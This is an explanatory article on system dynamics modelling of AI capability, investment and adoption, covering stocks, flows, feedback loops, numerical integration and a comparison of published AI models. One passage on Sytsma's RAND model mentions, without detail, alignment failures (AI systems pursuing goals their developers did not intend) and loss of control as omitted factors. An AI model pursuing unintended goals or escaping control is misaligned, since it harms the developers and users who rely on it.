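# System dynamics models of AI capability, investment and adoption

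## Stocks, flows and feedback loops

System dynamics is a method for simulating systems whose parts affect one another in feedback loops. A modeller lists the quantities that build up or drain away, writes an equation for how fast each one changes, and has a computer calculate their values month by month or year by year. Its early users studied factory employment and urban decline. Researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence, because AI developers' computing power, number of users and ability to raise money all depend on one another.

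Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started system dynamics after joining its new management school in 1956. He had spent the Second World War working on feedback controls for radar antennas and gun mounts. As Forrester recalls in *The beginning of system dynamics*, managers at General Electric could not explain why their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later laid off half the staff. He asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, ruled notebook columns for inventories, employees and orders, and calculated the decisions' weekly effects by hand. He found that employment could swing even when orders stayed constant. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Jay Forrester’s Shock to the System*, he then checked this explanation against past fluctuations at the factory.

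Forrester's book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) dealt with industrial firms. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, calls it the founding work of the field. Forrester later modeled cities and then the world. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which grew out of the world model, made the method famous with simulations in which population and industry outgrow the planet's resources and collapse. Economists soon disputed this result.

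### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that accumulates and can be measured at an instant. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains. Installed AI chips are a stock, measured in chips, while installations and retirements are flows, measured in chips per year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the stock of chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 had computing power equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s. Stocks can also be intangible, such as the users of a chatbot, the rules in force and public distrust of AI.

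*A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) describes stocks as the memory of a system, which only flows can change. A firm that stops buying chips, for example, still has the ones it bought earlier. Stocks and flows are easy to confuse in AI statistics. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. If installations kept growing 2.7-fold a year, the stock's growth would slow towards the same rate.

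Cumulative sales can also be mistaken for the stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, but that total doesn't subtract retired chips, so it matches the stock only while few have retired.

### A chip stock worked by hand

Suppose a firm owns 100,000 AI chips, installs 50,000 a year and retires 20% of its stock each year. The 20% is a parameter, a fixed number in an equation. The whole model is one line:

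change in stock per year = 50,000 − 0.2 × stock

In the first year the firm retires 20,000 chips and installs 50,000, so it ends with 130,000. In the second it retires 26,000, because it has more chips, and ends with 154,000. In the third it gains 19,200. Installations stay the same while retirements rise, and growth stops when the two are equal. This happens when 0.2 × stock = 50,000, so the stock is 250,000. Modellers call this an equilibrium, because the firm still installs and retires 50,000 chips a year but the total doesn't change. A firm that started with 400,000 chips would retire 80,000 in the first year while still installing 50,000, and its stock would shrink towards 250,000.

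Retirement here forms a balancing loop, a chain of causes that returns to its start and counteracts the original change. More chips lead to more retirements, which reduce the number of chips. If the model is calculated in one-year steps, the stock closes one fifth of its remaining gap to 250,000 each year, so it changes quickly at first and then more slowly.

Little's law, which holds for any stock in equilibrium, gives the same answer more quickly. Retiring 20% a year means that a chip lasts five years on average, and 50,000 chips a year times five years is 250,000 chips. The result is proportional to the lifetime, so Epoch AI's estimate that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years would put the equilibrium between 150,000 and 300,000. The meaning of "life" is also open to argument. Fortune (2026) reports that the big cloud companies spread the cost of their AI hardware over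 roughly five or six years, and cites a critic who says the chips stop paying for themselves much sooner. A modeller who is unsure of the lifetime can run a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the lifetime at random from a stated range for each of many runs and looking at the spread of results.

### When installations depend on the stock

In the example so far, the firm installs 50,000 chips a year whatever happens. Now suppose it rents out its chips and spends part of the revenue on new ones. More chips bring more revenue, which pays for more installations, which add more chips. This is a reinforcing loop, a chain of causes that returns to its start and enlarges the original change.

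The firm's purchases now follow a decision rule, a formula for how people act on what they can see at the time. Many economic growth simulators, which model output, capital and technology with production functions, instead have a planner or household choose the best investment plan for the whole future.

The table compares three installation rules. Retirement is 20% a year in each case, and the figures are for the end of the year.

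| Year | 50,000 a year | 40,000 a year plus 10% of the stock | 50% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 130,000 | 130,000 | 130,000 |
| 2 | 154,000 | 157,000 | 169,000 |
| 3 | 173,200 | 181,300 | 219,700 |
| 5 | 200,848 | 222,853 | 371,293 |
| 10 | 233,894 | 295,396 | 1,378,585 |
| Final level | 250,000 | 400,000 | none |

All three rules give 50,000 installations in the first year, so a modeller cannot distinguish them from one year of data. After ten years, the largest stock is almost six times the smallest. Under the 50% rule, the firm adds 50% of its stock each year and loses 20%, so the stock grows 30% a year for as long as the rule holds.

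OpenAI started with about as much computing power as this imaginary firm and grew far faster. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million a year after that. A constant inflow cannot produce that pattern. Either a reinforcing loop or outside investors who put in more money every year for their own reasons could produce it, so the growth curve alone does not prove that revenue is driving the growth.

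The middle column contains a reinforcing loop, yet the stock levels off. This is explained by the loop gain, which is the change that returns to a variable after one trip round the loop, per unit of original change. *Gain of a Reinforcing Loop*, an appendix to the textbook *Strategic Modelling and Business Dynamics*, calculates the gain by imagining the loop cut at one link, changing the variable there by one unit and measuring what comes back once everything has settled. Suppose the firm has one extra chip, and that extra is held constant. Under the 50% rule, the firm can buy another half a chip a year with what the extra chip earns. Since chips last five years on average, those purchases build up to 2.5 extra chips, so the gain is 2.5. If the firm reinvests only 10%, the gain is 0.5.

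A reinforcing loop sustains growth when its gain is above one. Below one, each round adds less than the round before. If the gain is one half, one extra chip leads to another half a chip, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total, including the first chip, approaches two. The loop therefore doubles the firm's stock of chips. Purchases of 40,000 a year would support 200,000 chips without the loop and 400,000 with it.

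The system dynamicist George Richardson, in *Loop Polarity, Loop Dominance, and the Concept of Dominant Polarity*, analyses an equation of the same form, which economists use to model how household spending raises incomes and so leads to more spending. He thinks the idea of gain is unnecessary here. In his analysis, the equation has a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop, and the balancing loop dominates. The reinforcing loop dominates if a slightly larger stock increases the net flow, and the balancing loop dominates if it reduces the net flow. Under the 50% rule, an extra chip raises net growth by 0.3 chips a year, so the reinforcing loop dominates. Under the mixed rule, it lowers net growth by 0.1 chips a year, so the balancing loop dominates. Either way, finding a reinforcing loop in the AI industry is not evidence of runaway growth until someone has quantified it.

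Dominance can also shift from one loop to another. Suppose the firm's sites have electricity for only a million chips, and its 30% growth rate falls linearly to zero as the stock approaches that number. The reinforcing loop dominates up to 500,000 chips, half the maximum, and the balancing loop dominates after that, so the stock follows an S-shaped curve over time.

### Delays

A delay is the time between a cause and its effect, such as the time between ordering a data centre and running it. Some delays hold up material, such as chips on order. Others hold up information. For example, investors may take a year to notice that demand has changed.

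Delays matter most inside balancing loops. Suppose a firm has 100,000 chips, wants 200,000 and retires none. Each year it orders enough to cover its current shortfall, but delivery takes two years. It orders 100,000 now. A year later nothing has arrived, so it orders another 100,000. The first batch then brings it to its target, and the second, a year later, takes it to 300,000. The firm could have avoided this excess by counting the chips already on order. If it cannot afford to run 300,000 chips and has to cut back, the result is overshoot (growth beyond a sustainable level) followed by a fall.

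### What a causal loop diagram leaves out

Many modellers begin with a causal loop diagram, which uses arrows to show which variables affect which. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two variables move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. For the chip firm, one loop runs from installed chips to revenue to installations and back to installed chips, and all three arrows have plus signs. The other loop runs from installed chips to retirements with a plus sign and back with a minus sign. A loop is reinforcing if the product of its signs is positive and balancing if the product is negative.

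The diagram contains signs but no quantities, so it doesn't show which loop dominates. Two firms that install chips only out of revenue have the same diagram, even if one reinvests enough to add 50% to its stock each year and the other enough to add 10%. If both retire 20% of their chips each year, the first firm's stock grows by 30% a year and the second's shrinks by 10%.

More subtly, the arrows do not show which variables are stocks. Richardson illustrates this with an epidemic in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*. Diagrams of the time often labelled the arrow from the infection rate to the number of sick people "S", for "same direction". But when the infection rate falls, the number of sick people keeps rising, because new infections still add to it and nobody recovers in his simple version. The same applies to chips. If the firm with 130,000 chips cuts its installations from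 50,000 to 40,000 and retires 26,000, its stock still grows by 14,000. Richardson recommends reading the sign on such an arrow as "adds to" or "subtracts from", and drawing boxes round the stocks.

A stock-and-flow model is a set of equations for stocks and flows, with starting values and parameters, that a computer can run forward in time. Some recent work on AI uses diagrams precise enough to translate directly into equations. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how far AI can speed up its own development, and its diagrams use a separate symbol for every place where a flow accumulates into a stock.

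### How a computer steps the equations forward

The simplest procedure is Euler's method, and the table of chip stocks above used it. The manual for Vensim, a simulation package, lays out the steps. The program sets every stock to its starting value, calculates all the flows from the current stocks, and updates each stock:

stock at the next step = stock now + time step × net flow now

The simulation then advances one time step and repeats the calculation until the end date. The method can handle circular causes because the stocks at each step determine the flows, which in turn determine the stocks at the next step.

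Euler's method treats the flows as constant within each step. If the firm's chips wear out throughout the year, the exact stock under the fixed rule after t years is 250,000 − 150,000 × e^(−0.2t), which gives 194,818 after five years. The yearly steps gave 200,848, about 6,000 too many, because they ignored retirements among chips installed during the year. Half-year steps give 197,698 and quarter-year steps 196,227. Each halving of the step roughly halves the error. *Integration Methods and DT* (isee systems, 2010) therefore gives the working rule of halving the time step and rerunning the model until the results stop changing.

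Runge-Kutta methods, which average the flow over several points within each step, are often far more accurate than Euler's method. In a compound interest example with quarter-year steps, isee systems found a largest error of 1.6% with Euler's method and 0.0077% with the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method. Runge-Kutta methods are less suited to sudden jumps, and a model of AI may have several, such as an export ban that starts on a fixed date.

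A time step that is much too long can make a simulation show behaviour that the underlying model does not have. Teaching material from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a model of managers whose expectations adjust over 0.1 months, simulated in steps of 0.25 months. Each step corrects by 2.5 times the gap between expectation and target, so the managers' expectations overshoot and appear to fluctuate. Modellers who find boom and bust in a simulation of AI investment should check that it persists with a shorter time step before trusting the result.

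### The loops around AI

A basic system dynamics model of AI starts with a loop of five variables. More capable models attract users, users bring revenue, current and expected revenue attract investment, investment buys computing power, and computing power makes the next models more capable. The research organisation RAND describes a similar loop of capability, deployment and reinvestment, and argues that it could turn an early lead in advanced AI into a lasting one.

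In a shorter loop that doesn't involve customers, better models help researchers find better algorithms, which in turn improve the models. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one variable when another rises by 1%. They multiply these elasticities to get the strength of the loop, so one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak.

Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter threshold than a loop gain above one. They ask when the growth rate itself would rise, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The chip firm with the 50% rule doesn't meet this threshold, because it has a gain of 2.5 and grows without limit, but always at 30% a year. In the paper's calibration, growth accelerates if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, makes AI research at least 15% more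 productive. The paper's rough estimate, based on AI engineers' reports of their own speed-up, is about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and rising.

Balancing loops slow growth. More data centres use up the available electricity, chips and capital, which makes the next data centre slower or more expensive to build. A longer loop runs through public opposition and regulation. Wider use of AI causes more visible harm, which adds to public anger, and anger leads to rules that slow deployment or construction. Anger and rules are both stocks, and a law can take years to pass, so the industry may grow a great deal between the first protests and the first binding limits.

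## Deciding what the model is for, and what has been built so far

A model that included every feedback loop involving AI would be too large for anyone to understand or check. Modellers therefore begin with a specific question and use it to decide what to include. To answer "Could public opposition slow data-centre construction in the United States before 2035?", a model will need data centres, public anger and planning rules, but probably not the number of AI researchers. "How will AI change society?" is too broad to help, since almost any variable could matter.

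Narrowing the question helped the independent researcher Mohammadhashem Moosavihaghighi produce a model that runs. *Analyzing the Impacts of AI Development and Adaptation on Human Life* (2024) maps feedback loops for AI's effects on economic growth, jobs, health care, privacy and public trust, and identifies deciding what to include as the main challenge. The running model appears in *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact* (2025), which covers only unemployment, inequality and government policy in the United States.

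The question also determines the time span. If a law takes five years to get from the first protests to enforcement, a three-year simulation will show no regulation, whatever its equations. A longer span means the model has to calculate more, because quantities that hardly change over two years can change a great deal over twenty. A modeller looking two years ahead can treat the number of chip factories as fixed. Over twenty years, high chip prices would lead firms to build more, and the model has to calculate how many.

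Many simulations start in the past, which lets modellers compare the early years with real data. Researchers at DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company, simulate data centres and their electricity use from 1980 to 2060 in *Feeding the Machine* (Özgün, McConnell and colleagues, 2025). Moosavihaghighi's US model runs from 2000 to 2035, although the paper gives its time span as ten years, which fits only the forecast.

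### What goes inside the boundary

Modellers call a variable endogenous if the model calculates it from other variables, and exogenous if they supply its values from outside. In the DNV model, the price of computing, the efficiency of chips and the number of data centres are endogenous. The number of internet users is exogenous. It affects the demand for data centres, but in the model cheaper AI services cannot bring more people online. The model leaves out government regulation and the spread of renewable energy.

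A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups research AI risk, faced these choices in 2026 when it built a model of how regulation might pause AI. The team began with detailed parts that proved hard to connect. It then wrote plain-English stories about feedback loops, and included a variable only if it helped complete a loop from one of them. Each story had to bear on rules that limit AI's capabilities and be supported by published research. The team broke a variable down further only if it mattered to the whole system, its simulated values disagreed with known patterns, and adding inputs would make it more accurate.

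What a model leaves out can determine its result. The model of the chip firm with the 50% rule leaves out financing, and the firm grows to almost 1.4 million chips in ten years. Suppose instead that revenue pays for only a fifth of the firm's purchases and lenders pay for the rest. The firm makes no repayments, and the lenders stop once it owes more than its chips would cost to buy new. For six years the firm grows exactly as before, to about 483,000 chips. By then it owes the price of 510,000 chips, so the loans stop. With revenue alone, the firm can buy new chips equal to only 10% of its stock each year while it retires 20%, so the stock shrinks by 10% a year, to about 317,000 in the tenth year.

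The two models give identical chip numbers for six years, so a good fit to those years is no reason to prefer the one without lenders. Only the model with lenders can produce a crash, but it doesn't always do so. If the lenders tolerate debts of up to 1.4 times the price of the chips, the boom never ends, because the firm's debt levels off at about 1.33 times that price. A modeller who adds lenders therefore has to find out how much debt real lenders accept.

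Forecasters made a similar mistake about the early internet. In 1999 a Forbes article predicted that the internet and personal computers would use nearly half of US electricity within a decade. As Özgün and colleagues recount, all computing and internet equipment used only a few per cent by the mid-2000s. They think such forecasts extrapolated past growth and gave too little weight to efficiency improvements. In their own model, operators respond to high energy costs by installing more efficient chips.

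The DNV model, however, includes no political response, so it cannot show a backlash growing as firms build more data centres. The researchers can impose something like one by limiting the power supply. When they cut the available grid capacity to 50% and 25% of its normal level, AI data centres used much less power.

En-ROADS, a climate simulator from Climate Interactive, has a similar limit. It represents data centres as a separate sector but has no control for restricting AI. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs* advises users to imitate a restriction by weakening the assumptions that drive growth. A separate control sets how much AI raises productivity across the economy. It cannot go below zero, so users studying economic damage from AI have to lower economic growth by hand.

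The productivity control is also set to zero by default, so the standard run covers only part of AI's effect on the climate. It counts emissions from powering data centres but leaves out those from faster economic growth due to AI. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* describes the omitted effect as potentially the larger concern.

### The models that run

The table compares six models that produce simulations, two of which are introduced here. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) examines when investment in a technology leads to boom and bust. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse, as in the 1980s. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) examines when one group of countries could turn an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) into permanent economic dominance. AGI means AI that can do any work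 a human can. The loop of capability, deployment and reinvestment described earlier comes from this second paper, a RAND study.

| Model | Question | Main stocks and variables | Loops | Time span | Source of numbers | Equations published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Can public concern and regulation limit AI's capabilities? | Capability, safety, harm, public grievance, regulation | Capability speeds its own growth; harm leads to regulation; lobbying delays it | Up to AGI, where many assumptions break down | The team's judgement, guided by research literature | Yes, inside the online model |
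| Moosavihaghighi | How will AI investment affect US unemployment and inequality? | AI investment, wealth, unemployment, inequality | 6 reinforcing, 5 balancing | 2000–2035 | US official statistics and industry reports | No, only a stock-and-flow diagram |
| Roman and Bertolotti | When does investment lead to boom and bust? | Supply, demand, investment and market capacity for each technology | Sales attract investment, which raises supply; supply uses up demand; technologies enlarge one another's markets | No calendar dates | Illustrative values | Yes, with code |
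| Sytsma | When does an early lead become permanent? | Gaps between two blocs in technology, deployment, hardware and sometimes capital | Deployment improves technology and the reverse; income pays for hardware; imitation narrows the gaps | A fixed horizon | Wide ranges, based on evidence where it exists | Yes |
| Özgün and colleagues | How much electricity will data centres use? | Data centres, their computing and power capacity, chip production | 5 reinforcing, 4 balancing | 1980–2060 | Scaling laws for chips; electricity prices from a broader energy model | Five formulas |
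| Climate Interactive | How will data centres affect energy use and emissions? | Computing per unit of GDP, energy per unit of computing, past use | 3 reinforcing, 2 balancing | To 2100 | Estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA), DNV and Deloitte | The main formula, in words |

Sytsma's model comes from economics. It uses a production function, which calculates output from capital, labour and technology, and it treats AGI as a perfect substitute for human workers. Its feedback loops would still look familiar to a system dynamicist, because the gaps between the two blocs accumulate over time as stocks do, and widening one gap can widen the others. Savings rates are fixed rather than chosen by households planning for the whole future.

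Sytsma's model tracks gaps between the two blocs, so a slump that hit both equally would leave every variable unchanged. This suits a question about relative power, but it means the model can't predict how large the AI industry will be. The model also leaves out misuse, alignment failures (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and loss of control. A leading bloc can therefore lose its lead through a rival's efforts but not through an accident with its own AI.

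Roman and Bertolotti's model has an equally narrow boundary. They name a regulatory shock as one possible trigger of an AI winter, but their equations contain no regulator. The busts in their simulations come from supply, demand and investment. They also assume that a technology's market capacity, the level up to which demand can grow, never shrinks, even when demand collapses.

The US model takes the actions of foreign AI developers as given. To estimate how competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek would affect American workers, Moosavihaghighi tests two responses by US firms. In the model, unemployment in 2035 is 6.5% if they invest more and 4.8% if they cut their own research and adopt DeepSeek's models. The modeller chooses the response, and that choice largely determines the result. In the AI Safety Camp model, the only core loop that limits capability runs through regulation, so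 the core loops cannot produce a slowdown caused by a shortage of money or electricity.

Some of these models are much easier to check than others. Roman and Bertolotti print every equation and a list of parameter values, so a reader can rebuild their model in an afternoon. Moosavihaghighi's paper includes a stock-and-flow diagram but not the equations. The System Dynamics Society's *Conference Proceedings* (2025) list supporting files for that paper but none for the DNV study.

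A formula from the DNV study shows why the files matter:

share of planned data centres that firms can build = the smaller of (available grid power ÷ power required) and (available chips ÷ chips demanded)

If there is enough power for 60% of the planned data centres and enough chips for 80%, firms build 60%. But if there is twice as much of both as they need, the printed formula gives 200%, twice what firms planned. The running model presumably caps the share at 100%, which a reader with the file could check. The formula also has no term for money. Profits affect how many data centres firms want, but Özgün and colleagues describe no lenders or outside investors, so a withdrawal by lenders cannot end their simulated boom.

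A model's numbers can also differ from the published sources they are based on. In En-ROADS, data centres use about 810 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. The IEA, one of the sources Climate Interactive used to set its assumptions, puts the 2025 figure at about 485. Both figures are supposed to cover all data centres, and one year's growth is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A few other simulations cover parts of the subject. Laddha, Ogueda and Seshaiyer (2025) connect generative AI with data centres, emissions, resource use and the workforce through linked differential equations, which give rates of change as stock-and-flow models do. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) examines whether the world model behind *The Limits to Growth* can represent the environmental effects of computing. Özgün and colleagues also describe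 a 2024 model by Paccou and Wijnhoven that has four scenarios for AI's electricity use up to 2035 and accounts for public concern.

Few system dynamicists seem to be working on the growth of AI itself. Many of the AI papers at their 2025 conference are about using AI to build models, including one on how ChatGPT writes a complete model for the Vensim software.

### Studies that stop at a diagram

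More studies draw the loops without simulating them. For a poster at the 2026 System Dynamics Conference, Hong, Liu and Wang interviewed 16 early-career technology workers in China. In one of their reinforcing loops, AI makes workers more productive, managers then expect more, and workers rely on AI more to keep up. In a balancing loop, the extra work makes people resent AI and use it less. The researchers cite 12 of the 16 interviewees in support of each loop. This is decent evidence that workers feel both pressures, but it doesn't show which is stronger.

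The poster nevertheless contains forecasts. Its graphs extend Chinese labour statistics into separate paths for 2025 and 2026, and the researchers write of simulations that lead to empowerment, overload or control. Yet they call their diagram conceptual and leave stock-and-flow simulation to future work. The paths may turn out to be right, but they don't come from equations for the loops. A reader who finds numbers or curves beside a causal loop diagram should check whether equations produced them before giving them any weight.

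Another 2026 conference paper, *Societal Change in the Age of AI*, examines why organisations that invest heavily in AI often gain little from it. It draws on a literature review and consultations with six experts on security, management and inclusion. Its diagram connects investment with social inequality and security threats, including threats from insiders who use AI. The paper concludes that inclusion would stabilise the system, but leaves later research to measure whether its effect is strong enough.

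*The Capability-Friction Dynamics* (Najafabadi, Luna-Reyes and DePaula, 2026) applies the same method to government. In its diagram, political pressure to deploy AI quickly takes money and attention away from managing data well and from helping citizens understand it. Public services then produce biased results, and trust in government suffers. The diagram is meant as a roadmap for future simulations. The hard part of building them will be deciding how to measure trust, how quickly it recovers after a scandal, and how much money political urgency diverts, none of which has to be settled to finish a diagram.

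### Two views of what the model is for

Some modellers want the simulated output and draw the diagram to get it. Others think the main benefit is having to state exactly what causes what, and use the simulation mostly to check that their statements are consistent. The AI Safety Camp team draws this distinction and takes the second view.

Moosavihaghighi's US paper uses its model for the numerical results. It ranks policies by their effects on unemployment and inequality in 2035, and gives unemployment to a tenth of a percentage point. A government could use such numbers directly if they were reliable, so a model built to produce them needs good data and demanding tests.

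The AI Safety Camp team wanted to understand the causes. Its model measures variables such as capability on a scale from zero to one, and when a simulation gives an implausible result, the team looks for a mistake in its assumptions. Critics of system dynamics object that precise numbers make poorly understood ideas look settled. The team replies that, in its experience, putting numbers on vague ideas exposed unexamined assumptions and made it aware of more things it didn't know.

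This is a good reason to build a model, but it answers only half of the objection. People who see only the finished graph haven't had that experience and may take the curve for a forecast. Also, if modellers keep revising a model until its results seem plausible, those results are not independent evidence for what they already believed. The team hasn't yet tested how much the model's results depend on the chosen parameter values, and considers this the natural next step.

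Simulations can also show their makers that their expectations were wrong, which is a reason to take the results seriously. Forrester traced General Electric's swings in employment to the company's own decisions. He also checked his calculations against the factory's history, which gave other people a reason to believe him.

Several modellers in the table fall between the two views. Sytsma runs thousands of combinations of parameters to find out which conditions make a lead grow or fade, not to make precise forecasts. Roman and Bertolotti look for the level of investment at which steady growth gives way to boom and bust. Both projects need simulations, because a diagram can't show where a threshold lies, but neither needs to predict the year accurately. Climate Interactive lets users choose their own assumptions and encourages them to try the whole range of credible projections for data centres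 in 2030, which it says differ by more than a factor of ten.

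## Modelling the growth loop from capability to users, revenue and compute

The main growth loop runs from computing power to capability, users, revenue, investment and back to computing power. To simulate it, a modeller needs a formula for each link, and researchers have measured some links much better than others.

### From computing power to capability

Researchers know most about how computing power affects capability. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates from Epoch AI in which 1% more training compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. Each doubling then adds about 4.5 points and each tenfold increase about 15, whatever the starting level. A firm that wants its models to improve steadily therefore has to keep multiplying its computing power. Since 2010, AI developers have increased training compute four- to fivefold a year.

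Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute in this formula, because they let a developer reach a given score with less compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would add about 8 to 15 points to the score each year. A modeller who leaves out algorithms will wrongly attribute their effect to chips.

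AI firms use most of their chips to run experiments and answer customers' requests rather than to train new products. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%. A simulation with a single stock of chips therefore needs a decision rule for dividing them among these uses. If the firm uses more chips to serve customers, it earns more this year but has a weaker model to sell next year.

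### From capability to revenue

A better model attracts customers only if it beats the alternatives at work they want done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, but the company's annualized revenue ended the month at roughly $50 billion, about where it had been two months earlier. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributes this partly to the model's poor reception. Google and Anthropic were also competing hard for the same customers.

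A model of one company therefore needs its rivals' capabilities as well as its own. A model of the whole industry can ignore customers who switch, because they only move revenue from one developer to another, but it still needs prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, a small amount compared with its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. If competition pushed prices down further, use could grow rapidly while revenue stayed flat.

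It helps to split revenue into the number of users and the revenue per user. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, roughly double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). Over a similar period, ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half, from 0.8 billion to 1.2 billion, so revenue per weekly user rose from about $25 a year to $33. Some of this money comes from businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software, so the typical ChatGPT user brings in less. Still, a simulation that counted users and held revenue per user constant would have missed about half of the growth.

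### Data and experience from use

More capable models attract more use, which also produces data that developers can train on to make later models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their diagrams but found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data, so a modeller has to largely guess how strong the loop is.

The guess should start with how much use adds to the stock of training data. If a customer's contract forbids training on its conversations, its use brings revenue but no data. Many other conversations repeat what the developer already has. Data may also be a weaker limit than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues note that one line of research finds that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data.

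Developers also learn from experience, for example how to answer a request with fewer calculations. Modellers often represent this with a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. With an illustrative fall of 20% per doubling, an eightfold rise in cumulative use would cut the cost of an answer by about half. Lower costs allow lower prices, which increase use. Cumulative use never falls, so in this formula a slump in use slows learning but doesn't reverse it.

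### AI that speeds up AI research

The shorter loop, in which AI helps improve its own algorithms, needs a stock of algorithmic efficiency that grows with each discovery. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes this loop as Anthropic's core business plan. He reads Anthropic as arguing in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop.

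Evidence on the loop's present strength is plentiful but hard to combine. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers put their own speed-up from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, an estimate of roughly four times in an Anthropic document, and a report that the code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But an engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help.

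The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a project can go. Suppose a project takes a week of programming and a week of experiments, and AI makes the programming ten times faster. The project now takes 1.1 weeks, so research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to the algorithms used to train models. If AI improves only some of the steps in training, progress speeds up until the other steps account for most of the cost, and then slows again. They expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to be much better at some parts of the work than others.

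AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips used this way can't also run experiments or serve customers. A simulation that adds AI researchers without taking their chips from other uses will overstate the strength of the research loop.

A model of this loop may need two variables for capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from the broad abilities that most customers pay for. If AI research improves only the narrow ones, the research loop can speed up for a while with little effect on revenue. A simulation with a single capability score cannot show this, because any gain that speeds up research also attracts customers.

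### Skilled researchers as a stock

AI companies can buy chips faster than they can train experienced researchers. A simple model of this has two stocks, newcomers and skilled researchers. Hiring adds newcomers, training turns them into skilled researchers, and departures reduce both stocks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training takes a year and that a laboratory with 1,000 skilled researchers hires 1,000 newcomers. Each newcomer does half the work of a skilled researcher and takes up a fifth of a skilled colleague's time. The 2,000 people then do the work of 1,300 skilled researchers. If the laboratory had hired 2,000 newcomers, its 3,000 people would have done the work of 1,600. In either case, research output will keep rising for a year after the laboratory stops hiring, as the newcomers finish their training.

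Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic seems to have kept up this pace. The Chinese site Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) reports that the company's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. Quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in that time. If Huxiu's per-employee figures are based on annualised quarterly revenue, staff numbers grew about 2.6-fold. These staff counts include sales and support employees, so a modeller who uses them to estimate growth in researcher numbers has to assume that the mix of jobs stayed the same.

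How quickly the research workforce can grow also depends on the model's boundary. A laboratory can grow quickly by hiring from its rivals, but this does not add to the industry's total number of skilled people. In a model of the whole industry, new researchers have to come from universities or other fields, and they may need several years of training.

### A model with one stock

The simplest working version of the loop leaves out capability, users and staff and connects capital directly to revenue. Call the value of all the chips and data centres K. Each dollar of capital earns v dollars of revenue a year, each dollar of revenue brings m dollars of investment, and a share d of the capital wears out each year. Then:

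change in K per year = m × v × K − d × K

so capital grows at the rate mv − d.

As an invented example, suppose each dollar of capital earns 40 cents a year (v = 0.4), each dollar earned brings $2 of investment (m = 2), and a fifth of capital wears out each year (d = 0.2). In the first year, $100 billion of capital earns $40 billion, which brings $80 billion of investment, while $20 billion of capital wears out. Capital therefore grows by $60 billion, or 60%. One extra dollar of capital brings 80 cents of investment a year, or $4 over an average life of five years, so the loop gain, mv ÷ d, is 4.

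The table shows what happens when only m changes.

| Investment per dollar of revenue (m) | Growth rate per year | Loop gain | Capital after five years, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 4 | $1,049 |
| 1 | 20% | 2 | $249 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1 | $100 |
| 0.25 | −10% | 0.5 | $59 |

These figures use yearly steps. With very short steps, the top row would reach about $2,009 billion, because new capital would start earning at once. Real data centres take years to build and need electricity, and the model includes neither constraint.

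### Dependence on outside finance

When m is 2, the firm invests twice its revenue. Even if it had no wages or electricity bills, outsiders would have to supply half of the investment. That half is $40 billion in the first year and $262 billion in the fifth. Their contribution must grow 60% a year to keep the growth rate constant. A firm without outside funding can invest only the revenue left after running costs. If those costs take half of the revenue, m is 0.5 and growth stops.

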